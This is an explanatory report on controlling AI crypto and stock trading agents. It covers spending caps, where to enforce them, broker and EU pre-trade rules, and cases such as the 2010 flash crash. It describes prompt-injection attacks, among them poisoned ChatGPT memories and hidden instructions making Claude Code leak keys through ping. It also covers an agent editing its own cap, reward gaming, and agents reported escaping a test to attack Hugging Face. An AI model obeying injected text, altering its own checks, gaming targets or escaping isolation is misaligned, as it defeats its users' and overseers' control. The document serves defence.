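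This is a good reason to limit which pools the agent may use. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) likewise finds sandwich attacks far more profitable in small pools, and suggests this is why the attacks are so common among new tokens. An agent looking for the next popular token will often trade in such pools.

The agent can also send its transaction privately, so that it does not wait in public view. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) counted 123,030 sandwiched public swaps and 3,126 sandwiched private ones on Ethereum in November and December 2024, although private swaps were more than twice as common overall. By its figures, bots sandwiched about 3 in 100 public swaps and 4 in 10,000 private ones. Trading bots probably sent many of the private swaps, so an ordinary user may gain less than this comparison suggests. The median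 loss on a sandwiched private swap was $27, and the largest was $2,745.

Sending a trade privately still leaves the user dependent on the companies that handle it. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz et al., 2026) looked for attacks on protected trades across six blockchains over three years. It found 30,607 on Ethereum, apparently all by one operator. Nearly two-thirds of those victims' trades had passed through auctions that show pending trades to outside bots, which are supposed to trade only after the user. The study also found 28 million attacks on Solana, with a net profit of about $345 million, and none on Arbitrum or Monad.

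The risk of sandwich attacks depends heavily on the chain. In *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026) studied rollups, which are networks that process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. On rollups with private queues, they judged most apparent sandwiches to be false alarms and found that the median attack lost money.

A regular schedule can make a trade predictable even if nobody sees it while it is pending. Heimbach and colleagues found three wallets on Base, a rollup run by Coinbase, that each sold similar amounts of ether for various new tokens, with a sale roughly every two minutes. A bot placed its own trades in the neighbouring blocks, apparently by predicting the next sale. It succeeded only about half the time and made about $200 before fees, so the harm was small. But an agent that buys $500 of a little-traded token at noon every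 day is just as easy to predict. Randomly varying the time and amount within the caps makes its trades harder to predict.

### Choosing a route or leaving it to solvers

An agent can sign an intent order, which specifies the desired result and lets solvers choose the route. In DeFi, "intent" means only the conditions written into the order, which may differ from what the user wants.

*An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* (2024) compares intent-based trading to hiring someone whose interests differ from one's own. The user sets the conditions, and a solver fills the order only if the solver gains by doing so. UniswapX, for example, holds a Dutch auction, in which the price gradually worsens for the user until a solver accepts it. Competition should make a solver accept early, but if it doesn't, the order's minimum output limits the user's loss.

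| | Route built by the agent | Signed intent order |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Tokens, amount paid, pools and their order, minimum output, deadline | Tokens, amount paid, minimum output, expiry time |
| Left to others | When the trade enters a block, and which trades come before it | The route, the timing, and whether anyone fills the order |
| Source of a good price | The agent's search for pools | Competition among solvers |
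| Cost of failure | A network fee and a new quote | Usually only lost time |
| Main risk | Bots trade around the transaction | Few solvers compete, or the winner does not deliver |

A list of permitted pools does little to protect a signed intent order because the solver chooses where to trade. The minimum output therefore matters more. In the AAVE swap, the solver was free to send the trade through a tiny pool, and the order's limit price did not prevent this.

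Whether solvers get better prices depends on the trade. In *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes*, Yuminaga, Chen and Sui (2025) compared real orders from August 2023 to February 2024 on CoW Swap, 1inch Fusion and UniswapX with what the largest single Uniswap pools would have returned after fees. For swaps between USDC and ether, all three services generally did better than pools of Uniswap's older design, especially on trades above 100 ether. Only CoW Swap consistently did better than pools of the newer design.

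Small trades gained less from solvers. On 1inch Fusion, swaps of less than one ether tended to return less than a direct trade would have, and on UniswapX the advantage over direct trades disappeared below about five ether. A $500 purchase is well below both thresholds. Yuminaga and colleagues compared solvers with trades in a single pool, so solvers would find it harder to beat an agent that combines several pools. For the example account, direct trades in a large pool are probably good enough, while someone moving $500,000 has more to gain from solvers.

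Competition can also be limited. Two firms handled over 90% of UniswapX's volume, and three handled 80% of 1inch Fusion's. In the AAVE swap, a solver with a better route won two auctions in a row but never sent the transaction. It then stopped bidding, which left only the worst offer. CoW Swap's system had no way to detect this.

CoW Swap also listed the order's fill-or-kill condition, which requires it to fill completely or not at all, among the causes of the loss. For a large trade, the user can allow partial fills instead. With a sound price limit, solvers can then buy what the market can supply within that limit, and the rest of the money stays unspent. The order also needs a short expiry, since a solver may still fill it after the user has switched off the agent.

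### What tight limits cost

If the minimum output is too close to the quote, ordinary price movements make trades fail. The user pays part of the network fee for nothing, and the agent has to try again, perhaps at a worse price. Heimbach and Wattenhofer estimate the expected cost like this, where p is the probability that an attempt fails:

> expected cost of failures = p / (1 − p) × (cost of trying again + average loss from the price moving)

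Suppose one attempt in ten fails. Heimbach and Wattenhofer assume a network fee of $4, which puts the cost of retrying at about $1.50. If the price typically moves 0.2% after a failure, that adds $1 on a $500 trade. The expected cost of failures is then 0.1 / 0.9 × $2.50, or about 28 cents. A sandwich attack could take much more, $5 under a 1% price bound, so a fairly tight limit would be worth some failed trades.

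For trades up to $10,000 in eight Uniswap pools, Heimbach and Wattenhofer could always find a limit that made attacks unprofitable and kept the cost of failed trades low. For trades of $100,000 they sometimes could not, and they recommend splitting such trades. Ethereum's fees have since fallen, making both failed trades and attacks cheaper, so the right limits for a given trade have probably become tighter.

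Overall figures for failed transactions are a poor guide to failures caused by users setting their limits too tight. Mancino and Rezzoli cite a study of several large rollups in which over 80% of failed transactions were swaps, but bots that compete for the same profit often send duplicate transactions, knowing that most will fail.

Tight limits also make the agent miss trades. If ether jumps 5% on good news, the agent's purchases may fail several times as the price rises. The 1% bound will not stop the agent from offering more each time, because each new attempt starts from a new, higher quote. A fixed ceiling, such as $3,300 per ether, does prevent this. The user may then miss a profit but still has the money, which most people can tolerate.

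Some limits can harm users by blocking trades they need. After the AAVE swap, Aave announced a default block on swaps whose size alone would worsen the price by more than 25%, which users can turn off. CoW Protocol, the project behind CoW Swap, warned that preventing trades "removes choice and can lead to terrible outcomes in some situations". For example, a borrower about to lose their collateral might sensibly accept a terrible price for a token they need to repay the loan. Aave's compromise also suits agents, provided only the user can turn the block off.

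### Looser rules for selling

The same caps can be too loose for buying and too tight for selling. Suppose the user set no exposure cap, and the agent has put all $10,000 into ether. Ether starts to fall by 10% a day, and the agent decides to sell everything. If the limit of $2,000 a day also applies to sales, this takes five days. The agent sells $2,000 worth on the first day before the price falls, and whatever is left loses 10% each night. The agent recovers about $8,370, so the cap has cost the user about $1,630. Selling everything on the first day at 3% below the quoted price would have cost $300.

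There is a good case for letting an agent sell more freely than it buys, because buying exposes more of the user's money to market losses and selling into dollars or USDC exposes less. A blocked sale also leaves the user with a holding that may keep falling, whereas a blocked purchase usually means a missed opportunity.

The policy has to define a sale narrowly for this to work. Swapping ether for another volatile token should count as a purchase of that token, subject to the purchase caps. The agent should be able to sell only what the account holds, because selling borrowed tokens creates a new risk. If the user allows borrowing, selling collateral without repaying the loan can also make the account riskier.

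Looser rules for sales also let a mistaken or manipulated agent do more damage. It could repeatedly sell everything at 3% below the market and buy it back. The $10,000 monthly cap on purchases limits this. Once the agent has spent the allowance, it can't buy the ether back, so the loss from selling at a poor price stays at about $300 unless the holding has grown.

For the example account, the user could remove the daily cap on sales and raise the cap per sale to $3,500. The agent could then sell the whole $10,000 in three trades within minutes. Each trade would be less than 0.3% of the large pool's ether, so a sandwich attack on it would be unlikely to be profitable. A single $10,000 sale would be just large enough to attract an attack.

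Sales should still have a price bound, but a looser one. The agent could first try to sell at no more than 1% below the quoted price, then accept up to 3% below if it hasn't sold after ten minutes. Each attempt needs a fresh quote, so the rule limits how far below the current market price the agent can sell, but sets no minimum price for ether. A user who fears selling into a brief crash could also require the price to have stayed low for ten minutes before the agent sells everything. That would prevent selling during most swings that reverse within seconds, but in a lasting crash the user would bear ten more minutes of losses.

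## Choosing where the limits are enforced

A limit protects the user only if some program checks every trade against it and can block any that break it. For the $10,000 account, that program could be the language model, the software around it, a service that signs transactions, the smart contract that holds the assets, or a broker's or exchange's order system. The choice matters most when the agent is faulty or someone has deceived it, because it may then ignore a limit that it enforces itself.

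### One cap in five places

Take the rule that the agent may buy at most $2,000 of ether in any 24 hours.

The easiest place to put a spending limit is in the model's instructions. The model then has to keep track of its purchases, add them up correctly and stay within the limit. It reads the limit as text, along with the news articles, web pages and messages it looks up while working. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware-based security for AI agents, points out that an agent's authority then exists only in natural language, so a malicious document can redirect the agent without anyone breaking into an account. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the second knows the limit only as the first described it.

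The software around the model can do the sum instead. When the model proposes a purchase, ordinary code adds it to the purchases of the past 24 hours and refuses it if the total exceeds $2,000. The code gives the same answer every time, and it can cover every account the agent uses. But it often runs on the same computer as the agent. An agent that can edit files there could raise the cap or delete the record of earlier purchases, which would reset the total to zero. It could do this without malice. For example, an agent told to fix whatever is blocking its orders might conclude that the cap is the fault.

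A signing service is a separate program that holds the key and signs only transactions that meet its rules. The agent can request a signature but has no access to the key. The service has to work out what the trade will do from the raw transaction, which is easy for a swap in a well-known pool and hard for a call to an unfamiliar contract. It should refuse to sign anything it can't decode. Some services run on secure hardware that can prove which program is running, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* notes that this proof cannot directly establish that the agent's request still matches what the user intended.

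If a smart contract holds the assets, every computer that maintains the blockchain applies the contract's rules. The agent cannot get round a spending cap by switching to other software, because the network would reject any purchase above the cap. However, the contract can use only the data on its own blockchain, and whoever has the owner's key can usually change the rules.

A broker or exchange can refuse an order before it reaches the market, using a system the agent can't access. Coinbase lets users set caps for their agents. At many brokers, though, the limits protect the broker and the market, and users may not be able to set their own, such as $2,000 a day.

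| Place | Who can change the rule | What it can see | Does it hold if the model errs or someone deceives it? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | The user, and in effect anyone whose text the model reads | Everything the model reads, including its reasons for a trade | No | The model forgets, misreads or drops the rule |
| Agent's own software | Anyone who can edit its files or settings, sometimes including the agent | Every trade that passes through it, at any venue | Yes, if the agent cannot alter or bypass the check | An action that nobody thought to check |
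| Signing service | Whoever administers the service | Every transaction it signs, but no brokerage orders | Yes, if the agent has no other key | It signs a transaction it cannot decode |
| Smart contract | Whoever has the owner's key | Assets, amounts, addresses and times on its own blockchain | Yes, unless the contract has a bug | The limit leaves something out, or a thief gets the owner's key |
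| Broker or exchange | The broker or exchange | Orders in its own accounts or market | Yes, for the limits it has | The limit is too high to help the user |

### Why an instruction to the model is not a limit

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several US universities and elsewhere, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component. An operating system blocks a program from opening other programs' files rather than relying on it to stay out of them. Similarly, something outside the model should check each action against the policy before it takes effect, and the model should have no way to act that bypasses this check.

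The case rests largely on past attempts to make models resist manipulation. Developers have marked off trusted instructions from outside text and built detectors for hidden commands, but persistent attackers have got past both. The researchers conjecture that attackers will always be able to get past defences inside the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) is slightly more cautious, judging that full resistance seems infeasible for the foreseeable future. It concludes that an agent's safeguards must keep working even when an attacker controls the model's output.

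*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that better models could still reduce the number of bad requests that reach the outer checks. A user who trades small amounts with a model that reads only prices faces less risk of manipulation than one whose agent reads social media all day. But both users can work out how much a cap would save them in a bad week, and neither can do so for an instruction to the model.

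The same study examines eleven real attacks on AI agents. None involved a trading agent, but two apply easily to trading. One planted false entries in ChatGPT's stored memories, which made the app send later conversations to the attacker. A trading agent that keeps its limits in its own notes has a similar weakness, since a single deceptive web page could change the limits it follows.

The other attack was on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it could run ping, a simple network test, without asking. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and send them out through ping. A trading policy can have the same gap if it forbids transfers but allows swaps with any pool. An attacker could create a worthless token, set up a pool for it and persuade the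 agent to buy, which moves the money just as a transfer would.

Attackers can also take over an agent through its controls. In 2025, someone got into the dashboard of Aixbt, an AI agent that comments on crypto markets, and made the agent send 55.5 ETH. In May 2026, attackers compromised wallets at Bankr, a service that makes crypto trades in response to chat messages. Because the Aixbt attacker used the dashboard, that loss is weak evidence of how easily a stranger can trick a model. But it shows why an instruction such as "never send funds to strangers" does not enforce a limit, since someone who can command the agent can also tell it to do otherwise. A cap in the wallet would have limited the loss if the attacker could not also change the cap.

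Checks outside the model can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they got around their isolation through shared infrastructure. Those agents ran with reduced safeguards, so a retail trading agent is less likely to try anything similar. Even so, the program that checks its trades should run on a separate machine or under a separate login.

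Instructions are still useful for preferences that no program can check, such as "avoid companies whose accounts look doubtful". If the model doesn't follow such an instruction, the caps enforced elsewhere still limit how much it can spend.

### What US brokers must check

A US broker with direct access to an exchange has to run pre-trade controls under Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule. This was the rule behind the charges against Knight Capital. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the controls must reject:

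- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a total credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders whose price or size is unreasonable, whether singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates
- orders for securities that the customer may not trade.

The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control" and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually. SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that only the broker can adjust a customer's credit limit during the day, so an agent with the user's login can't raise it. The staff also require automated checks wherever an electronic system helps to execute an order, whether a person or a computer created the order.

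The rule's credit limit is meant to stop a customer from spending more than the broker can safely cover, so it may not protect a user from bad trades made with money already in the account. If an agent spends all $10,000 in an account on one doubtful stock in a morning, the broker may see nothing wrong because the account held enough to pay for it.

A small broker may also reach the exchange through a larger one. The rule then applies only to the larger broker, and SEC staff explain that the larger broker must limit the credit of the small broker, which is its customer. One limit may therefore cover thousands of users. The larger broker can ask the small one for assurances about individual customers, but an agent could empty one account without coming near the shared limit.

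The rule covers securities and not futures, so it would not normally apply to an agent's purchases of ether.

Brokers do not always apply the rule well. FINRA's *Market Access Controls*, a summary of inspections from 2017, describes a firm whose system accepted one more order after a customer passed their credit limit, and only then began blocking orders. Other firms had added trading venues without adding controls for them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, which has more recent findings, describes firms that set unreasonable limits for their type of business, left some order types out of their price checks, or did not ensure that temporary limit increases expired. A user can easily make the last of these mistakes by raising a cap for one large purchase and forgetting to lower it.

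### What the EU rules add

In the EU, Article 15 of a regulation known as RTS 6 lists the pre-trade controls for investment firms that use algorithms to trade. As published in the UK under the title *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the article requires:

- price collars, which block orders outside set prices, both order by order and over a period
- maximum values and volumes, which block unusually large orders
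- message limits, which cap how many orders a firm can send, change or cancel
- execution throttles, which count how often a strategy has run and disable the system after a set number, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

A collar that compares the latest price with the price an hour earlier would stop an agent from moving the price a long way through many purchases that each stay within the 1% price bound. The throttle also differs from a daily cap in that the system does not restart by itself the next morning.

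A firm may release a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk department must verify the decision, and a designated person must authorise it. A user has no risk department, but could refuse to raise any limit on the day the agent hits it.

On 26 February 2026, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which explains how it expects firms to apply these rules. The briefing grew out of a review of pre-trade controls after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The review found that most firms had such controls but ran them in different and not always robust ways. ESMA (2026) states in its announcement that the briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what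 supervisors expect.

In the briefing, ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. A hard block stops an order that exceeds a limit, and traders must not be able to override it themselves, whether by changing the limit or by splitting the order into smaller ones. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold and lets the order through if the trader confirms it. ESMA suggests that confirming should take an active step, such as typing the order in again.

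A soft block that lets an order through once it is typed again makes a person think twice, but it may slow a software agent by only a second if the agent can answer the warning itself. The warning therefore has to go to the user. The user might set it at $1,500 of purchases in 24 hours and set a hard block at $2,000, which would be the only effective limit while they are asleep.

ESMA also expects firms to check the total when an algorithm splits a large order. Suppose the agent decides to buy $6,000 of ether, more than the policy allows in a day, and splits the purchase into twelve $500 orders, each within the per-trade cap. A check on the original $6,000 order would reject it before the first purchase, whereas a daily cap would let the first four small orders through. The firm must also add up the small orders as it sends them, in case a faulty program keeps buying after the original order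 is complete.

The EU rules on algorithmic trading do not mention AI, so ESMA applies the existing duties to it. Firms should allow for the risks of signals from generative AI and other advanced models when they set their limits, and should consider testing again after retraining a model. They should also watch for small adjustments that add up to a different system. Compliance staff need a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. CMS doubts that many AI tools can meet this requirement. The limits are easier to apply to AI, since a cap on order value works the same way whatever produced the order.

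The rules are less clear for a customer who connects an agent to a retail broker. ESMA considers trading algorithmic if a computer determines any detail of an order beyond where to send it, even if a person approves the order. When one market participant's algorithm creates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm is responsible for complying with RTS 6. Read broadly, that might include a broker that takes orders from customers' agents. CMS finds it unclear how this would work, or whether the regulator meant only outsourced trading. ESMA expects even firms with no algorithmic trading to have some controls against mistaken orders, so a European broker should have basic checks either way.

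Exchanges run their own checks. Under the related rules in the FCA's *Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, they must block orders that are unusually large or far from set prices. These checks apply to each order, and a $500 purchase is unlikely to trigger them.

### A session key, step by step

On a blockchain, the user has to set up such checks, and several proposed standards for Ethereum describe how. One of them, ERC-7715, defines how an app requests permission from a wallet to trade without the user approving each trade. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* gives the example of an app that may spend 10 USDC a day on ether for a month. With that permission, the app could lose the user at most about 300 USDC.

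For the $10,000 account, a grant could work like this:

1. The agent's software creates a new key, the session key, and asks the user's wallet to give it limited powers. The request lists two permitted pools, $500 per trade, $2,000 in any 24 hours and an expiry date 30 days away.
2. The wallet shows the request to the user, who approves it with the owner's key. The agent never has that key.
3. The agent chooses a trade and signs it with the session key.
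4. The account contract checks the signature, then compares the pool, the amount, the recent total and the time with the limits.
5. If everything fits, the contract sends the USDC to the pool. If anything doesn't, the transaction fails and the USDC stays where it is, though the user may still pay a network fee.

With those limits and no others, the contract would respond as follows:

| What the agent submits | What the account contract does |
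|---|---|
| A swap of 500 USDC for ether in a permitted pool | Allows it |
| A swap of 600 USDC | Rejects it as too large |
| A fifth swap of 500 USDC within 24 hours | Rejects it because the total would reach $2,500 |
| A transfer of 100 USDC to an outside address | Rejects it because the address is not a permitted pool |
| A swap on day 31 | Rejects it because the key has expired |
| A swap of 500 USDC with a minimum output of zero | Allows it |
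| A swap of 500 USDC prompted by a false news story | Allows it |

The contract allows the swap with no minimum output because its limits cover what the agent spends, not what it receives. In a large pool the user might lose little, since a sandwich attack on a $500 trade would not be profitable, but in a small pool the user could lose most of the $500. To enforce the 1% price bound itself, the contract would have to compare the minimum output with a price feed. Otherwise the bound depends on the agent's own software, which makes the choice of permitted pools more important.

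*ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposes the request format and was still a draft in April 2026. It relies on ERC-4337, which describes accounts run by smart contracts, and on ERC-7710, which covers how the account records and passes on a permission. The crypto company Eco says that ERC-7710 is also a draft and that Coinbase's wallet has offered permissions based on ERC-7715 since 2024. A related proposal, EIP-7702, lets an ordinary account use contract code, so a user can set limits without moving the assets to a new address. The original key still has full control of the account, so the agent must not have it.

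Drafts can change, and wallets may offer different limits. Ethereum's *ERC-7715* has no complete list of permission types, so an app and a wallet can use any type that both support. It also warns that if two types share a name, an app could request one and the wallet could grant the other. A user can test a new permission by, for example, setting a $5 cap and having the agent try to spend $6.

A further Ethereum proposal, ERC-8196, deals specifically with AI agents. It would require a policy that sets the permitted actions and contracts, a maximum value per transaction, and start and end dates, with an optional daily cap. The wallet would also check that the agent is listed in a public register and has an acceptable risk score. It would keep a log in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so the user could detect changes to old entries.

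A model's answers vary between runs, so a dishonest hosting company could rerun the agent until it proposed a trade that suited the company. ERC-8196 would make this harder by requiring the agent to commit to its random input in advance. The proposal still counts manipulation by the host as a risk, and recommends using several independent hosts when a lot of money is at stake.

The required policy has gaps for a trading agent. It has no field for a minimum output, total exposure or the number of trades. It states the maximum value in ether without explaining how to convert other tokens. When an agent pays in USDC, the amount appears in the transaction's instructions, and no ether need be attached. A wallet that checked only the attached ether would count a swap of 50,000 USDC as zero. The risk check, by contrast, could block legitimate agents, because any trading agent shows signs of automation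 and wallets would have to refuse agents with strong signs of it if the check flags them as malicious.

### When no layer sees the total

An agent can stay within the limits at every venue and still exceed what the user meant to allow overall. Suppose a user who wants to hold at most $4,000 of ether sets that cap in a brokerage account, on a crypto exchange and in an on-chain account. The agent could buy $4,000 worth in each, using an ether fund at the broker, and hold $12,000 in total. If ether then halved, the user would lose $6,000 instead of $2,000. The agent could also run up fees by buying at one venue and selling at another all day, and each venue's records would include only purchases or only sales.

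Professional firms have the same problem. SEC staff require a broker that uses separate control systems for several exchanges to coordinate those systems. FINRA still finds firms that don't, such as those that fail to add up a customer's messages across venues. But each broker only has to count the trading that goes through it. If a user's agent trades with two brokers and on a blockchain, only the user has a reason to add up all three.

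The simplest solution is to divide the total in advance. The user could allow $2,000 of ether on-chain and $1,000 at each of the other two venues, for a total of $4,000. This works even though the venues share no information with one another, but the agent can't move an unused allowance to the venue with the best price. At a venue that offers no caps, the user can deposit only that venue's share and forbid borrowing.

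Alternatively, the user can send every order through a single program that keeps the running total. That program must hold the logins and keys for all the venues, because an agent with its own login could bypass it. It should also run where the agent can't alter it. If the program breaks down, the agent can't trade anywhere. A thief who takes control of the program can reach every account.

The program also has to count orders against the daily cap when it sends them, not when they fill. Suppose $500 of the cap remains and the agent sends two $500 orders to two venues at once. If the program counts only completed trades, both orders pass and the agent exceeds the cap by $500. RTS 6 prevents this by requiring firms to count every order toward their limits immediately.

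### What the checks leave out

Even a program that can read every account would have approved all ten ROAR purchases. Like the other checks, it compares amounts, addresses, prices and times with values the user chose, so it cannot determine whether a trade makes sense for that user.

Software could in principle write better rules from the user's own words. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes generating a policy from the user's instruction and proving mathematically that it enforces the intended constraints. The proof needs a precise statement of those constraints. It could establish that no sequence of trades takes the account above $4,000 of ether, but not that the user wanted $4,000 instead of $1,000. According to the paper, verifying that a policy captures what the user meant remains an open research problem.

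*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that people leave a lot out when they describe a task, and that the rest of the agent's conversation may contain text from untrusted sources. If a model has to turn "some ether" into a number just after reading a web page that recommends putting 80% of one's savings into crypto, it may write a cap of $8,000, which every layer would then enforce correctly. A user who lets a model draft the policy should therefore check each number before any layer applies it.

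## How an agent can keep every rule and still go against the user's intent

A user can check every number in a policy and still leave out something that matters, because nobody can write down what they want in every situation. Economists and legal scholars have long studied the same problem in agreements between people, under the name "incomplete contracts."

### Why no policy is complete

A complete contract would state what each side must do in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but the buyer surely doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas, and the seller doesn't mean to promise delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop.

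Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, and covering every case they can foresee may take more effort than it is worth. People also leave out conditions that no court could verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals people give AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons, and that better drafting will not remove them all.

A trading policy has to leave out even more than a contract does, because it can include only rules that a program can check. A judge can decide whether delivered peas were rotten, but no program could check an order against a rule such as "buy only companies with honest accounts".

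People also rely on law and custom to fill the gaps. A pea seller knows not to deliver rotten peas even if the contract doesn't mention them. A language model has learned enough about investing from its training to fill some gaps in the same way, but it may not do so every time. The checks outside the model can't do it.

### Five sources of the gap

Users leave some conditions unstated because they take them for granted. The user who told an agent to buy ROAR whenever it fell by 2% assumed that the company's financial statements were true, and would have said so if asked.

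A policy may also set a measurable target in place of the user's real aim. Suppose a user wants steady profits and tells the agent to keep at least 80% of its completed trades profitable. The agent can meet this target by selling every winner after a small gain and never selling a loser. After nine sales at a profit of $10 each and one unsold holding that is down $300, every completed trade has made money, but the user is down $210 overall. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar case in a boat-racing video game, where an OpenAI system scored more points by circling the targets than it could by finishing the race. According to Finder, FINRA has warned that a badly designed reward could lead a trading agent to make decisions that harm the investor.

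Circumstances can change after the user writes the rules. The user with the $10,000 crypto account chose a pool with 3,000,000 USDC, where a $500 trade was too small to be worth a sandwich attack. If the pool's owners withdraw most of their money and leave 100,000 USDC, the same trade becomes a possible target. The trade still meets the 1% price bound, even after the pool's fee, and the pool is still on the permitted list.

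Sometimes a user's plans change even though the market hasn't. Someone who decides to save for a car may forget that an agent is still buying ether with the money, and the agent can't detect the new plan from market data.

Finally, permitted steps can add up to a result the user doesn't want. Suppose an agent in an ordinary US brokerage account sells ROAR at a $400 loss on Monday and buys it back on Wednesday. The policy allows both orders, but US tax rules postpone the deduction for a loss if the investor buys the same shares again within 30 days, so the user may owe more tax that year.

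Drafting rules more carefully helps with unstated conditions and poor measures, but users can't anticipate changing their minds. People writing contracts sometimes leave terms open and agree to renegotiate once they know more. Giving a policy a short expiry date works similarly, because the user has to review the rules before renewing them.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, a US mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a falling market. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so a fund that sells E-minis gains when the index falls.

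The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*. The fund set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. If 20,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, for example, its target for the next would be 1,800. If volume rose to 60,000, the target would be 5,400.

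Trading volume is a reasonable guide to how much a calm market can absorb. In a panic, volume can also rise because frightened traders are selling to one another, which makes it a bad time to sell more. According to CNNMoney (2010), high-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the first sales, but the program sent more sell orders as volume rose. Share indices, already down more than 4% that day, then fell another 5–6% within minutes.

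By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Waiting buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed it for moments when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price too far at once. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause.

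When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 3:08, the price had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

The program followed the fund's instructions. A minimum price would have stopped the sales during the fall, but the fund would then have had only part of its protection if the market had kept falling. The fund could instead have set a slower maximum pace, such as 1,000 contracts a minute, which would have spread the whole sale over at least 75 minutes.

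Many small investors had stop-loss orders, which sell a share once its price falls to a set level, and these went wrong too. A basic stop-loss order has no minimum price, so the share sells for whatever buyers offer. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many came from small investors' orders. Someone who set a stop at $45 on a $50 share might have received $20 or less. The pause in the futures market did not prevent this, because shares traded elsewhere and reached their lowest prices after the pause.

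People still dispute how much of the crash the program caused. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), called the sales legitimate hedging and noted that they made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while they were being made. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and a large customer. Its percentages also make the program look small because the total volume includes every trade between intermediaries who bought and resold within minutes.

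Between 2:32 and 2:45, however, investors and others who were not just passing contracts on sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while buyers of the same kind bought only about 50,000, according to FOW. The program's 35,000 contracts exceeded that 30,000-contract gap. This doesn't prove that prices would have held without the program, since other traders would have behaved differently too.

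Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed an order of 75,000. This evidence supports the official account but is not independent of it, because the regulators relied partly on an early version of the researchers' analysis. The researchers also describe a challenge from Nanex, a market data company, which argued that the fund's program never sent orders that would trade immediately, the kind that push prices down most directly. A later study of the program's trades found that about half came from such orders. The program was probably a major cause of the fall in a market that was already weak, but nobody has established exactly how much of the fall it caused.

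### Lobstar Wilde

On 20 February 2026, Nick Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in crypto and told it to turn that into $1 million, according to the crypto news site ForkLog. His instructions included "make no mistakes", Finder reports.

Two days later, the agent tried to send a small tip to a stranger on the social network X and instead sent its entire holdings, which it said were worth about $250,000. The size of the intended tip is unclear. The agent's post on X mentions four dollars, but *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) reports that the agent sent 1,000 times as many tokens as it meant to, which would make the tip about $250.

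A $300 cap on each transfer, enforced outside the model, would have allowed either version of the tip and blocked the $250,000 transfer. If the tokens had no reliable price, Pash could have capped the number of tokens instead.

Lobstar Wilde's transfer was an ordinary error by an agent with unlimited authority over the money. Because the wallet had no limits, the transfer is a poor example of an agent that keeps to its policy but goes against its user's intent. A cap on each transfer is a good remedy for that kind of error, but it would have allowed every one of the ROAR purchases.

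### Language models trading real money

The largest published test with users' own money is DX Terminal Pro, a contest in February and March 2026. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,505 users each gave an agent ether to trade for 21 days, about 5,000 ether in all. The researchers work for DXRG, which ran the contest.

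Every agent used the same Qwen model. About every five minutes, each agent had to buy or sell one of twelve memecoins (tokens whose value rests mostly on their popularity) or do nothing. Users set five sliders, such as trading activity and trade size, and could add written strategies, but they couldn't pick trades themselves. The agents made about 300,000 transactions.

Software outside the model rejected any trade that broke the hard limits on size, price and permitted tokens, so every trade that went through met those limits unless the checks failed. The contract that held each user's money also let the agent swap tokens but not withdraw them, so the agent could not have repeated Lobstar Wilde's mistake.

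The study's best-known figure, 99.9%, is the share of trades that settled successfully on the blockchain after passing the checks. It leaves out trades the software rejected, and it doesn't measure whether users wanted the trades.

Barton and colleagues found that agents broadly followed the sliders, though the researchers give no overall rate at which trades matched users' instructions. Agents traded on 2.8% of their turns at the lowest activity setting and 16.8% at the highest. The trade-size slider moved the average purchase from about 2% of the available ether to about 95%.

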